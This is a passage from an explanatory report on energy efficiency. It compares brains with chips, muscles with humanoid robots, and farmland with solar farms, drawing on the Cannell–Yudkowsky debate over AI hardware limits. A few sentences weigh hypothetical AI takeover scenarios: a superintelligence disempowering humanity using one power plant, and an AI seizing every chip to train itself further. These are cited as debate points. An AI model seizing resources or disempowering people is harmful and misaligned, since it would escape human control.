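3. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information a noisy channel can carry. It is the bandwidth times log₂(1 + signal/noise), or 5 × 10⁹ × log₂(3.2 × 10⁹), about 160 billion bits a second.
4. Dividing 0.92 watts by 160 billion bits a second gives 5.8 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit. Over 100,000 millimetres, that is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

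(The steps here correct a small error in the original, which had 0.094 watts coming out of the cable and got 0.05 femtojoules.) The result is about 170 times lower than the lowest value in Cannell's range. No real equipment reaches the theoretical maximum rate, and a coaxial cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip. But ordinary copper can carry bits using much less energy than the supposed minimum, so the limit on chip wires must come from their size and voltage.

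### The prize and the narrower claim

The contest drew more than 100 comments. In July 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil. Cannell helped pay for the prizes. Erdil, who also worked on Ho and colleagues' estimate of the CMOS limit, had doubted that a cable could beat Cannell's bound by much. He suggested that someone check, which led to spxtr's calculation.

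Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk presenting Cannell's perspective, but now described himself as "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in computer design sensible. He called himself a layman, so his change of mind is weak evidence about the physics. The calculations, which use standard electrical engineering formulas, are stronger evidence.

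Cannell agreed in the comments on DaemonicSigil's post that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning irreversible computers that lose their bit energy as heat. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), he argued that the brain is near a Pareto frontier, where no design can improve in one respect without getting worse in another, such as size or speed. Reversible computers might use much less energy, but he expected them to be bigger, slower or more sensitive to noise.

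Cannell also argued against Yudkowsky's factor of a million. At 10 watts and 10¹⁴ operations a second, the brain uses 100 femtojoules per operation. Cutting that by a factor of a million leaves about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or less than 1 eV, which is too little for even one reliable bit in a conventional computer. Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky was either wrong or talking about reversible computers that nobody knows how to build at scale.

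That reasoning works if the machine has to reproduce each synaptic operation, an assumption Sandberg rejected. On that assumption, Cannell's figure of 1 femtojoule for a synapse can be checked against an estimate from outside the dispute, by Ho and colleagues. Their central figure for conventional chips implies about 0.85 femtojoules for an 8-bit operation, close to Cannell's. The brain's average of 29 to 290 femtojoules also covers wiring and upkeep. The table compares estimates of how much more energy-efficient than the brain a machine could be. The second row is this report's own calculation.

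| Limit | Possible improvement on the brain, per operation |
|---|---|
| Cannell, for a conventional computer of the brain's size | about 10-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, for 8-bit arithmetic on CMOS chips | about 30- to 340-fold |
| Yudkowsky, for the thermodynamic limit | about 500,000-fold |

The middle row leaves out main memory, which would use much of the energy in a real chip, so it is probably too generous. Yudkowsky's figure is plausible as a statement about thermodynamics, but it isn't a good guide to what an AI could build in its first weeks or months. Cannell was closer on that question, although the replies on wires show that his factor of ten isn't a physical limit.

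### Paying for more power

Even if Cannell were right that no machine could ever beat the brain's efficiency by much, an AI could still become far more capable than a person by using more energy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this objection in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He said a superintelligent AI could build a brain the size of a factory, and that the output of one power plant would probably be enough for it to disempower humanity. A 1-gigawatt plant could power 50 million machines as efficient as a brain (own calculation).

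Cannell's own figures support the objection. A brain-like machine running a thousand times faster than a brain would draw about 10 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use $1 of electricity in an hour and do as much thinking as a person does in a thousand hours (own calculation). Nobody has built such a machine, and cooling it would be difficult, but the cost of electricity would not be an obstacle.

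Byrnes made a similar point about present hardware in a comment on the contest. If an AI server used 1,000 times as much power as a brain and did comparable work, he wrote, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. Such a server would draw 20 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost $2 an hour. The table gives the cost at other levels of efficiency (own calculations).

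| Power compared with a brain | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 20 W | $0.002 |
| 100 times | 2 kW | $0.20 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $20 |
| 1 million times | 20 MW | $2,000 |

A machine would have to use about 3,600 times the brain's power before its electricity alone cost more than a worker paid the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. If half the electricity went to cooling and other equipment, the threshold would fall to 1,800 times. Hausfather's median agent session used 600 Wh, about four times what a brain uses in a seven-hour job, so today's systems are far below that threshold.

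The electricity supply could still cap the total number of AI systems. Cannell estimated that all the world's electricity, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run 250 million AIs drawing 20 kilowatts each, about 3% of the number of human brains. Byrnes did not find small numbers reassuring, since Hitler and Stalin each took over a noticeable part of humanity with a single brain. Cannell agreed that the supply of graphics chips was by far the tighter limit at the time. He expected energy to take up a growing share of costs as hardware stopped improving, and thought efficiency was already extremely important for robots, which have to carry their own power.

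### What the extra energy pays for

Digital computers use part of their energy to make every copy of a model behave the same way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop modern neural networks, explains that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but that this lets exactly the same model run on different machines. He calls such a model immortal because it can outlive any hardware that holds it. A brain instead learns to use the quirks of its own neurons. Hinton suggests that computers could learn this way on very low-power analog circuits. But the weights such a machine learned would suit only its own circuits, so another machine could not simply copy them. It would have to learn by imitating the first machine's answers, which is much slower.

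Copying takes little energy compared with learning. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 8 trillion bits. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to send a bit off a chip at 1 to 10 picojoules, so moving the whole model takes 8 to 80 joules, no more than a brain uses in four seconds. Sending it to another data centre would take more. People can't copy what they know this way. Someone who talked nonstop for a year, at 200 words a minute and about 10 bits per word, would convey roughly a billion bits, an eight-thousandth as much (own calculations).

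Digital systems can therefore collect far more experience than one person could. Cannell estimated that a person takes in about 10 billion tokens over 30 years, at 10 a second, and that GPT-4 may have trained on the equivalent of 1,000 human lifetimes. Thousands of copies of a model can also work on different data at once and then combine the changes to their weights. This advantage is much of what digital systems gain from using more energy, and comparing one brain with one running copy leaves it out. If AI companies switched to analog hardware to save energy, they might lose some of this advantage.

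### What AI systems of 2026 add

Present AI systems provide some evidence about how many operations a task needs. With 0.34 Wh, Bahi's reference value for a short chat answer, an H100 could do at most 1.7 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations. A person who spends an hour writing the same text uses 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10¹⁸ synaptic operations, at least 140 times as many. With the 600 Wh of Hausfather's session, an H100 could do at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is within the range for a brain working for seven hours (1.8 × 10¹⁸ to 1.8 × 10¹⁹). For a Rubin chip at 4 bits, the limits would be about ten times higher. The operation counts are this report's own calculations.

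These figures suggest Yudkowsky was right that a machine could do some intellectual work with fewer operations than a brain. But the advantage shrinks or disappears on long tasks, and the comparison is rough because a writer's brain also handles posture, vision and much else. The data give no evidence of a million-fold software gain over the brain on demanding work.

Cannell thought a sudden gain of that size was unlikely because evolution tried many designs over hundreds of millions of years and came to similar solutions in distant species, and AI researchers then found much the same ones. Yudkowsky's best-known counterexample was AlphaZero, a program that overtook centuries of human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing itself. Cannell replied that the program had trained on 5,000 of Google's chips and had played far more games than any person could in a lifetime,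 and that Go is too simple to use most of a brain's capacity.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a much higher estimate of the room for software improvement, about 13 orders of magnitude in effective compute (computing power adjusted for how well programs use it). It estimates that better chips could raise effective compute by about two orders of magnitude within the present approach, or six if they came near the Landauer limit. The lower chip figure fits Ho and colleagues' 310-fold gain over Rubin. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the software limit, so the figure of 13 could be off by many orders of magnitude. Still, even a firm limit on hardware efficiency would cover only part of what an AI might improve.

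Cannell's prediction that human-level AI would arrive only near the end of hardware progress looks doubtful. The best model in Zeinali and colleagues' comparison matched experts on 80% of software tasks, though only 28% of health-care tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems. When these systems appeared, chips could still become about 300 times more energy efficient, by Ho and colleagues' central estimate. In one respect, though, progress has looked more like Cannell's model than Yudkowsky's. Developers reached these results by using about 2.8 times as much computing each year to train their leading models, and no system has yet jumped from human level to far beyond it within days.

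Cannell's argument that a rapid jump would run out of chips has weakened since 2023, when he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If human-level AI took 10²⁶ operations to train and each further level took ten times as many as the one before, even an AI that seized every chip would need more than a week to get one level higher. By mid-2026, AI computing used tens of gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, 20 gigawatts would power about 14 million of them, which could do the same training in less than a day. Cannell thought only about a tenth of the world's chips were available to rent at any time, and a tenth of the 14 million would take about eight days (own calculations).

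## How do muscles and robots compare?

Software needs muscles or motors to move boxes or build a power station. Cannell expected people to stay useful after AI took most office work, partly because their bodies need little energy. Muscles are less efficient than electric motors, but current humanoid robots still use more energy than people for most of the same work, because their computers and electronics constantly draw power and their joints waste much of the remaining energy.

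### From food to movement

Muscles, like brain cells, run on ATP, which the body must first make from food. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024), a review comparing animals with running robots, puts the efficiency of turning fat into ATP at about 70%. The rest of the energy becomes heat.

Protein motors called myosin then use the ATP to pull on filaments in the muscle. Each ATP molecule releases about 20 kT, and muscle turns up to about 40% of that into work. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki, 2025) describes experiments that tracked single myosin heads as heat jostled them back and forth along the filament. A head grips firmly only when it happens to drift forward, which stretches a spring-like part that then pulls. A jolt of 8 kT, or 40% of the ATP's energy, comes about once in 3,000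 tries. At 100 microseconds per try, that takes 300 milliseconds, which matches the time real myosin takes per ATP near its best efficiency. The match supports the researchers' account, but they chose the 8 kT to fit the known efficiency.

Most animals' muscle fibres are somewhat less efficient, at around 30% according to Burden and colleagues. If both percentages are shares of the ATP's energy, 100 joules of fat provide 70 joules of ATP and 21 to 28 joules of work (own calculation). Heart muscle is less efficient. *An Equivocal Final Link*, which relies mostly on data from rats and mice, estimates that it converts 80% of the fuel's energy to ATP and 20% of the ATP's energy to work, or 16% overall.

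Efficiency also depends on how hard the muscle pulls. *Matching Mechanics and Energetics of Muscle Contraction Suggests Unconventional Chemomechanical Coupling* reports that a muscle's power peaks at about a third of its maximum force. Bicycle gears help riders stay near a good combination of force and speed.

Cycling is the standard test for whole-body efficiency because a machine can measure the power at the pedals. Cyclists usually turn 20 to 25% of the energy they use into pedalling. This is gross efficiency, which counts everything the body uses, including what it would use at rest. Suppose a rider's body uses 100 watts before any pedalling and 4 watts for each watt at the pedals:

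| Power at the pedals | Power the body uses | Gross efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 50 W | 300 W | 17% |
| 150 W | 700 W | 21% |
| 250 W | 1,100 W | 23% |

The muscles are equally efficient in all three rows, but the body's fixed 100 watts matters less as the rider works harder (own calculation). *Reliability of low‐power cycling efficiency in energy expenditure phenotyping* therefore prefers delta efficiency, the extra work divided by the extra energy, which is 25% throughout this example. But *A Comparison of Methodological Approaches to Measuring Cycling Mechanical Efficiency* (Matomäki, Linnamo and Kyröläinen, 2019) tested 14 active people and found delta efficiency unreliable. Gross efficiency is the better measure for comparing a worker with a robot, since the worker can't switch off the 100 watts.

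### From battery to joint

A robot's battery sends current through electronics that control the motors, and gears turn each motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement of the joint. Burden and colleagues put the efficiency of electric motors at over 90% at best. If the battery and the electronics each deliver 95% of the energy they receive, and the motor and the gears 85% each, the joint gets

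0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 65%.

That is almost three times the efficiency of a cyclist. But the comparison favors the robot because it starts with electricity rather than fuel. After losses at a power station and perhaps another 10% in charging, the joint delivers about 20 to 30% of the fuel's energy as work, much like a muscle (own calculations, with assumed efficiencies).

The biggest loss varies from joint to joint. Deniz, Vega and Parsons (2026), in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, measured an arm of the G1, a small humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Friction that rises with speed caused most of the loss in the wrist and one shoulder joint. In the elbow and another shoulder joint, most of the loss was heat in the motors' copper windings.

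Measurements on a whole robot give a lower efficiency than the calculation above. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 31-kilogram humanoid that can also roll on wheels. Standing still, it drew 74 watts from its battery for its computer, electronics and other parts, while its joints did almost no work. Walking took 128 to 173 watts, of which 28 to 54% reached the joints. Subtracting the 74 watts raises the share to about 65% at the two slower speeds, the same as in the calculation, and to 95% at the fastest speed (own calculations). The 95% is too high to be a true efficiency, probably because the method counts the power of braking joints as output.

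### Power, heat and holding still

Burden (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*, collected typical values for the parts of animals and robots.

| Per kilogram | Animal | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Power of muscle or motor | 50–350 W | 1,000–10,000 W |
| Peak torque (turning force) | 6–133 Nm | 14–164 Nm |
| Power from the energy supply | 1.2 kW | 10.9 kW (battery) |
| Stored energy | 6.7 kWh (fat) | 0.2 kWh (battery) |

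Motors easily beat muscles on power, but they only roughly match them on torque, and only with gears. Muscles produce two to five times as much torque per kilogram as motors without gears. The battery's power is less impressive than it looks, because the figure assumes a discharge rate that would empty the battery in 72 seconds.

Heat stops a motor from running at its peak for long. The heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator*, a 2020 study of miniature robots, found that robot actuators had on average 4.4 times the power density of their animal counterparts, but at peak output they heat up faster than they can cool. Larger robots have the same problem. X2-N sometimes failed to switch between feet and wheels when its ankle motors were too hot to produce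 enough torque. People cool themselves better, since blood carries heat from the muscles to the skin and a litre of evaporating sweat removes about 2.4 megajoules, equal to 670 watts of heat for an hour (own calculation).

Muscles and motors both use energy to hold a load in place, even though this does no mechanical work. In a muscle, myosin heads keep letting go and gripping again, and pumps keep moving calcium, so the muscle uses ATP and gives off maintenance heat. In a motor, the current that produces the torque heats the windings even when nothing moves. Doubling the gear ratio would halve the current and cut this heat to a quarter, but the joint would move half as fast and lose more energy to friction. Many humanoids use low gear ratios so that their legs can absorb impacts, so they need higher currents.

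People and robots can avoid much of this by letting a structure carry the load. A person can stand with straight knees, so that the bones take most of the weight, or put the box on a shelf. A robot can lock a joint or sit down. In *Stay Seated* (Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii, 2026), the G1 drew 111 watts standing and 101 watts sitting on a chair. The small difference suggests that most of its standing power goes to something other than holding up its weight. Its 421-Wh battery would last under four hours if it only stood still.

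### Cost of transport

Engineers compare the energy different bodies need to move with the cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance:

CoT = E / (m × g × d) = P / (m × g × v)

Here *E* is energy, *m* mass, *g* the strength of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), *d* distance, *P* power and *v* speed. The units cancel. A cost of transport of 0.3 means that moving 10 metres along the ground takes as much energy as lifting the same weight 3 metres with no losses.

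A 70-kilogram person walking at 5 kilometres an hour uses about 300 watts, including about 85 they would use at rest. Dividing this power by the person's weight and speed gives 300 / (70 × 9.81 × 1.39) ≈ 0.31, or 0.23 without the resting share. The table compares this with machines. The values for the car, cyclist and walker are this report's calculations from typical energy use.

| Mover | Cost of transport | Energy counted |
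|---|---|---|
| Electric car, 1,800 kg, 160 Wh per km | 0.03 | Battery |
| Cyclist, 20 km/h | 0.09 | Food, including rest |
| Person walking, 5 km/h | 0.31 | Food, including rest |
| MIT Cheetah, four-legged robot, 2010s | about 0.5 | Battery |
| X2-N on wheels, knees straight, 2026 | 0.32–0.67 | Battery |
| Unitree G1 walking, 2026 | 0.41–0.62 | Joint power only |
| X2-N walking, 2026 | 1.0–1.7 | Battery |

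*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the G1's values, which leave out the computer, the electronics and the heat in the motors. If the robot, which weighs about 35 kilograms, still draws its standing power of 111 watts while walking at one metre a second, that would add about 0.3 to these values (own calculation). A humanoid therefore uses roughly two to five times as much energy as a person to carry the same weight the same distance.

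Better control can close part of this gap. Choi and colleagues trained the G1's walking software in a simulation with gravity tilted by up to five degrees, as if the robot were walking downhill, and then gradually removed the tilt. They also rewarded movements that resembled recorded human walking. Together, the two methods cut the energy the real robot used to walk forward by a quarter, from a cost of transport of 0.58 to 0.44, with the same hardware. They tested each version in only two to six runs, and the tilt alone had an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

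The robot still didn't walk like a person. People get 40 to 50% of their positive joint power from their ankles, partly because tendons there stretch as the body moves over the foot and then spring back. In simulation, the G1's ankles provided only 5 to 11%, and its hips provided most of the power.

Walking robots can also be more efficient than people. Ranger, a simple robot built for distance records, walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one charge. Burden and colleagues put its energy use per kilogram per kilometre at half that of a person, but it worked only on a smooth track, and a small stone could have tripped it.

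### Body fat and batteries

Fat holds 39.5 megajoules per kilogram, and fat tissue is 87% fat. With 70% going into ATP, a kilogram of tissue supplies

39.5 × 0.87 × 0.70 ≈ 24 megajoules, or 6.7 kWh.

The batteries of four well-known four-legged robots averaged 0.19 kWh per kilogram, 35 times less than fat tissue supplies as ATP. Burden and colleagues round the difference up to 50 times. Motors narrow the gap because they waste less energy than muscle. If muscle turns 30% of ATP's energy into work, a kilogram of fat tissue yields about 2 kWh of work. If a robot's joints receive 65% of the battery's energy, a kilogram of battery yields 0.12 kWh, 16 times less (own calculations). Shi and Pikul (2025), a review with the four-legged robot Spot as its case study, also found that robots move about as efficiently as animals but store over ten times less energy for their weight.

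Range follows from the cost of transport. The total weight cancels out, leaving

range = (energy per kilogram of store × store's share of body mass) / (CoT × g).

A four-legged robot with 9% of its mass in batteries and a cost of transport of 0.5 could go about 13 kilometres. A person with 18% body fat has enough energy stored in that fat to walk about 2,000 kilometres (own calculations). Nobody could use all of it, but people do walk for days on very little food.

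This advantage matters most in places without electricity. Burden (2024), in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the review, points out that it disappears if there are petrol stations or sockets along the way. A factory has plenty of sockets, so the practical question there is how much time a robot loses to charging.

The manufacturer UBTECH said full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours (TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026)). Four months later, it announced the Walker S3, a 59-kilogram industrial robot that it says can work for up to eight hours and change batteries without shutting down (TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026)). Digit 5, from the US company Agility Robotics, should work for 90 minutes after a nine-minute charge, according to IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了*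 (2026), a Chinese news report. Agility's previous model worked two hours for every hour of charging, or 16 hours a day. The company is aiming for more than 20, with early trials due in 2027.

### Why animals still outrun robots

Animals run farther than robots, turn and jump better, and cope better with rough ground or injury. To find out why, Burden and colleagues divided runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. They compared representative animals and robots on each subsystem, using measures that depend little on size, such as power per kilogram. They left out technologies that no working robot runner uses, such as nuclear reactors.

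Engineered parts matched or beat biological ones on almost every measure. Carbon fibre is several times as stiff as bone for its weight, cameras can detect single photons, as eyes can, and network cables carry signals with less delay than nerves. Biology was clearly better at storing energy, and brains have far more neurons than the brain-like chips used in the comparison. The review concluded that animals outrun robots mainly because their parts work together better.

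CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* (2024) describes how a thigh muscle moves the leg, produces its own power from fat and sugar, and contains nerves that sense pressure and pain. A robot usually has a separate battery, motor, sensor and circuit board for these jobs, joined by cables and brackets that add weight and can fail. Engineers who improve one ability, such as forward speed, may make another, such as turning, worse.

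The argument works by elimination, so it depends on having chosen the right measures. Burden acknowledges that measures of individual parts evidently don't predict how well the whole robot runs, and he wants new measures of how parts work together. As an example of how little computing good movement may need, he cites a tiny parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons while developing and can still fly and find hosts.

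Robots have become faster since the review. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), a four-legged robot ran 100 metres in 11.67 seconds and reached 11.65 metres a second, beating the previous outdoor record of 8.89 for four-legged robots. The human record for 100 metres is 9.58 seconds, and cheetahs are much faster. The robot's hip motors were already close to their limits. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) found that most four-legged robots' top speed rises roughly in line with motor power, and concluded that stronger motors alone won't close the gap with animals. These results support Burden's view that the remaining problem is design, and no known physical law keeps robots from catching up.

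### An eight-hour handling shift

Warehouse work is a more useful comparison than running. Suppose a worker lifts and carries boxes for eight hours and uses an average of 250 watts, including breaks, for a total of 2 kWh. About 0.7 kWh of that is resting metabolism, which the worker would need anyway, so the job adds about 1.3 kWh.

Manufacturers rarely publish the average power of a working humanoid, but battery life gives an estimate. A 59-kilogram robot with 9% of its mass in batteries, at 0.19 kWh per kilogram, carries about 1 kWh. If that lasts two to four hours, the robot draws 250 to 500 watts, including its onboard computer. The computer could account for a good part of that power. The Walker S3's computer is rated at 2,070 trillion operations a second, the same as Nvidia's Jetson Thor robot computer, which draws 40 to 130 watts.

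A robot may also use a model in a data centre to plan its work or recover from mistakes. An H100 chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, so running them for the whole shift would use 11.2 kWh. If ten robots shared the chip, each would account for 1.1 kWh.

Speed also matters, because a robot that works half as fast needs 16 hours to do the worker's eight-hour job. The table combines these assumptions and allows for a 10% loss in charging (own calculations).

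| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's average power | 250 W | 350 W | 500 W |
| Remote computing per robot | None | A tenth of a chip | One chip |
| Speed compared with the worker | Same | Half | Half |
| Energy for the worker's eight-hour job | 2.2 kWh | 8.5 kWh | 31 kWh |
| Compared with the worker's 2 kWh | 1.1 times | 4 times | 16 times |

In the high case, remote computing uses more than twice as much energy as the robot itself, so smaller models or better chips would help more than better motors. In the low case, the robot roughly matches the worker, but only if it works at the same speed. The Walker S3 might come close if UBTECH's claimed eight-hour runtime holds for heavy work. At 350 watts, that would take 2.8 kWh of batteries, which would make up about a quarter of the robot's weight at the battery density assumed here.

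These figures leave out the energy needed to grow the worker's food and to build the robot, both of which can be large. They also leave out the energy the worker uses for everything else in life. The average American uses 74 kWh over eight hours, which is more than the robot uses even in the high case.

Electricity for the job would cost about 85 cents in the middle case and $3 in the high one, at 10 cents per kWh. The worker would earn $58 at the US federal minimum wage (own calculations). So people are efficient at physical work, but this saves an employer very little money. A slow robot can also make up for its speed by working longer. If it works half as fast as a person, it does as much in a 20-hour day as the person does in ten hours.

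Reliability probably matters more than energy for now. Maxam (2026) reports in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that robots sorted parts for a full shift and that their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% by July. Even at 98%, a robot that handled 1,600 parts in a shift would make 32 mistakes (own calculation), and somebody would have to notice and fix them.

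### Wheels and fixed machines

Wheels move goods over a flat floor more efficiently than legs or arms. At the same speeds, the X2-N robot used two to five times as much battery energy per metre walking as rolling with straight knees. When it rolled at one metre a second, about two thirds of its battery power was the 74 watts it also drew standing still, so the rolling itself took very little (own calculations). A cart or trolley can carry a much heavier load with a similar amount of electronics.

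Fixed machines save even more because they don't have to carry themselves around. Lifting a 10-kilogram box one metre takes 98 joules, so lifting 1,600 boxes in a shift takes 44 Wh. A worker doing this uses 2 kWh, about 45 times as much, mostly to keep their body running, walk, and raise their own weight each time they bend and stand up. A hoist that turned 65% of its electricity into lifting work would use about 67 Wh, plus whatever its electronics drew between lifts (own calculations).

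Legs are still useful on stairs, on rough ground and in buildings designed for people. X2-N was built to use both wheels and feet, and it takes about two seconds to switch between them. While supporting its full weight, it completed all 30 switches from feet to wheels and 27 of 30 from wheels to feet. But an AI that could design its own factories would have little reason to fill them with humanoids. It could lay flat floors and use conveyors, carts and fixed arms, as car makers already do, so the efficiency of human walking would matter much less there.

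## How much work does a field of sunlight yield?

A warehouse worker's food and a robot's electricity can both start as sunlight on the same piece of farmland. Tracing the energy from the field to the finished work includes losses that a comparison of muscles and motors leaves out, mostly on the food side. The example below is one hectare (10,000 square metres, about one and a half football pitches) of flat land in central Illinois. If each square metre gets 1,500 kWh of sunlight a year, the hectare receives 1,710 kilowatts, averaged over day and night (own calculation).

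### From sunlight to grain

Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculated how much of sunlight's energy a plant could keep under ideal conditions. Most crops, including wheat, rice and soybeans, are C3 plants, named after the three-carbon molecule they first make from carbon dioxide. Maize and sugar cane are C4 plants, which first make a four-carbon molecule. This extra step takes energy but avoids photorespiration, a wasteful reaction with oxygen.

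| Energy left after each step | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100% | 100% |
| Wavelengths the leaf can use | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Light the leaf absorbs | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| All photons reduced to the energy of a red one | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Energy available to do work | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Energy stored in sugar | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| After photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
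| After the plant's own respiration | 4.6% | 6.0% |

Blue photons carry more energy than red ones, but a leaf can use only as much as a red photon carries and gives off the rest as heat. Building one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar takes at least eight photons in a C3 plant and twelve in a C4 plant.

The best field crops usually reach only about a third of these limits. Leaves use dim light efficiently, but in full sun they use less than 10% of the photons they absorb. Soybeans in an Illinois trial in 2002 turned about 1.5% of the sunlight they intercepted into plant matter, and 60% of that went into the seeds. Because the field is bare or half-grown for much of the year, the beans stored only about 0.2% of the energy in the year's sunlight (own calculation).

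Maize does better. In the ten US states that grow the most maize for ethanol, the average yield in 2022 was 429.7 bushels per hectare, or about 10.9 tonnes, according to Sturchio, Gallaher and Grodsky (2025), in *Ecologically informed solar enables a sustainable energy transition in US croplands*. At 3,600 kilocalories per kilogram, that is an average of 5.2 kilowatts of food energy per hectare, or 0.3% of the sunlight (own calculation).

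Most of the world's fields yield less. At the global average yields in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021), a hectare produces 3.5 kilowatts of food energy as maize, 1.9 as rice, 1.8 as wheat and 1.3 as soybeans. Sugar beet, which people could not live on alone, produces the most, at 6.0 kilowatts (own calculations).

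### From sunlight to electricity

A typical solar panel turns about 20% of the light that hits it into electricity. A solar farm converts a much smaller share of the sunlight on its site, because it needs gaps between the rows to keep panels from shading one another. Heat, dirt and electrical equipment cause further losses. Leger and colleagues compared the output of 628 solar farms with the sunlight falling on their sites. The median farm turned 4.9% of that sunlight into electricity, and farms between the 30th and 70th percentiles turned 4.1 to 5.6%.

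Farms in sunnier places were less efficient, perhaps because panels lose voltage when they get hot. The formula Leger and colleagues fitted to this pattern gives an efficiency of about 5.1% for the Illinois hectare, or an average of 88 kilowatts (own calculation). An ordinary solar farm is therefore about as efficient as photosynthesis could theoretically be, and 17 times as efficient as a good maize field.

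Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, outlined 736 US solar plants on satellite images and got higher figures. The median yield was 1.10 GWh per hectare a year for plants with fixed panels and 0.97 GWh for plants with panels that follow the sun, or averages of 125 and 111 kilowatts per hectare (own calculation). They counted only the land that the arrays occupy, which at one Nevada plant was 69% of the leased site. However, their sample ends in 2019, and panels have improved since.

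### Multiplying out the two chains

The table below follows both chains to the end. Americans waste 30 to 40% of their food supply, so the table assumes that people eat 65% of the grain. It assumes that a labourer does 75 watts of mechanical work for eight hours a day and uses 100 watts at rest plus 4 watts for each watt of work. The labourer then needs 4.8 kWh of food a day to do 0.6 kWh of work, an efficiency of 12.5%. For the robot, the table assumes that the grid and storage lose 10% of the electricity, charging loses another 10%, and the joints get 65% of the battery's energy.

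| Step | Efficiency | Average power left |
|---|---|---|
| **Maize and muscle** | | |
| Sunlight to grain | 0.3% | 5.2 kW |
| Grain to food eaten | 65% | 3.4 kW |
| Food to muscle work, over a whole day | 12.5% | 0.42 kW |
| **Panels and motors** | | |
| Sunlight to electricity | 5.1% | 88 kW |
| Grid and storage | 90% | 79 kW |
| Charging | 90% | 71 kW |
| Battery to work at the joints | 65% | 46 kW |

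The electric chain delivers about 110 times as much mechanical work from the same hectare. If the robot's joints got only 28 to 54% of the battery's energy, as in the walking tests of X2-N, the ratio would be about 50 to 90 (own calculations). In the notes to *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* (Clamons, 2025), the reviewer Casey Handmer similarly estimates that solar panels yield about 100 times as much mechanical or chemical work as biomass.

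The last step in turning sunlight into thinking is a brain or a chip. The average American eats 2,501 kilocalories a day, or 121 watts, so the 3.4 kilowatts of maize would feed 28 people, whose brains would use about 560 watts in total. The solar electricity would run 57 H100 chips with their supporting equipment, and the chips alone would draw about 40 kilowatts (own calculations). How much thinking the people and the chips would each get done depends on the task, as the earlier comparisons of people and AI showed.

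### Meat, and the fuel behind food

Feeding 28 people from a hectare assumes that they eat only maize. Faunalytics' *Redefining Agricultural Yields*, a summary of a study of world crop use, gives more realistic numbers. The United States fed 5.4 people per hectare of cropland, but could have fed 16.1 if it had used its crops only as food for people. China fed 8.4 of a possible 13.5, and India 5.9 of a possible 6.5.

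Much of the difference comes from livestock, which use most of their feed to stay alive and keep warm. *Environmental sustainability of food production and consumption* cites a US estimate that a calorie of beef takes 37 calories of plants, a calorie of pork 12, chicken 9, and eggs or dairy 6. Even with no waste, the Illinois maize would feed 43 people directly, but only about five if fed to chickens or one if fed to cattle (own calculation). Cattle can eat grass from land too dry or steep for crops, so a calorie of beef doesn't always displace 37 calories of human food.

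Farms, factories, shops and kitchens also use fuel and electricity. In *Estimating energy consumption and GHG emissions in the U.S. food supply chain*, Armstrong, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate that the chain used 7,510 petajoules of primary energy in 2016 (a petajoule is 10¹⁵ joules). Farming, including fertiliser and animal feed, used 31%, and homes and restaurants used 32%. The total is about 740 watts per American, six times the energy in the food they ate. The estimate leaves out packaging materials and the manufacture of equipment.

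Estimates of the energy used per unit of food eaten are higher when they count more activities. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Households accounted for more than one-third of U.S. food-related energy use* puts the food system's 2012 energy use at 11.9 quadrillion Btu, including making kitchen appliances and driving to the shops. That is about 10 units of energy for each unit eaten (own calculations). The University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems' *U.S. Food Systems* (2026) gives 13.

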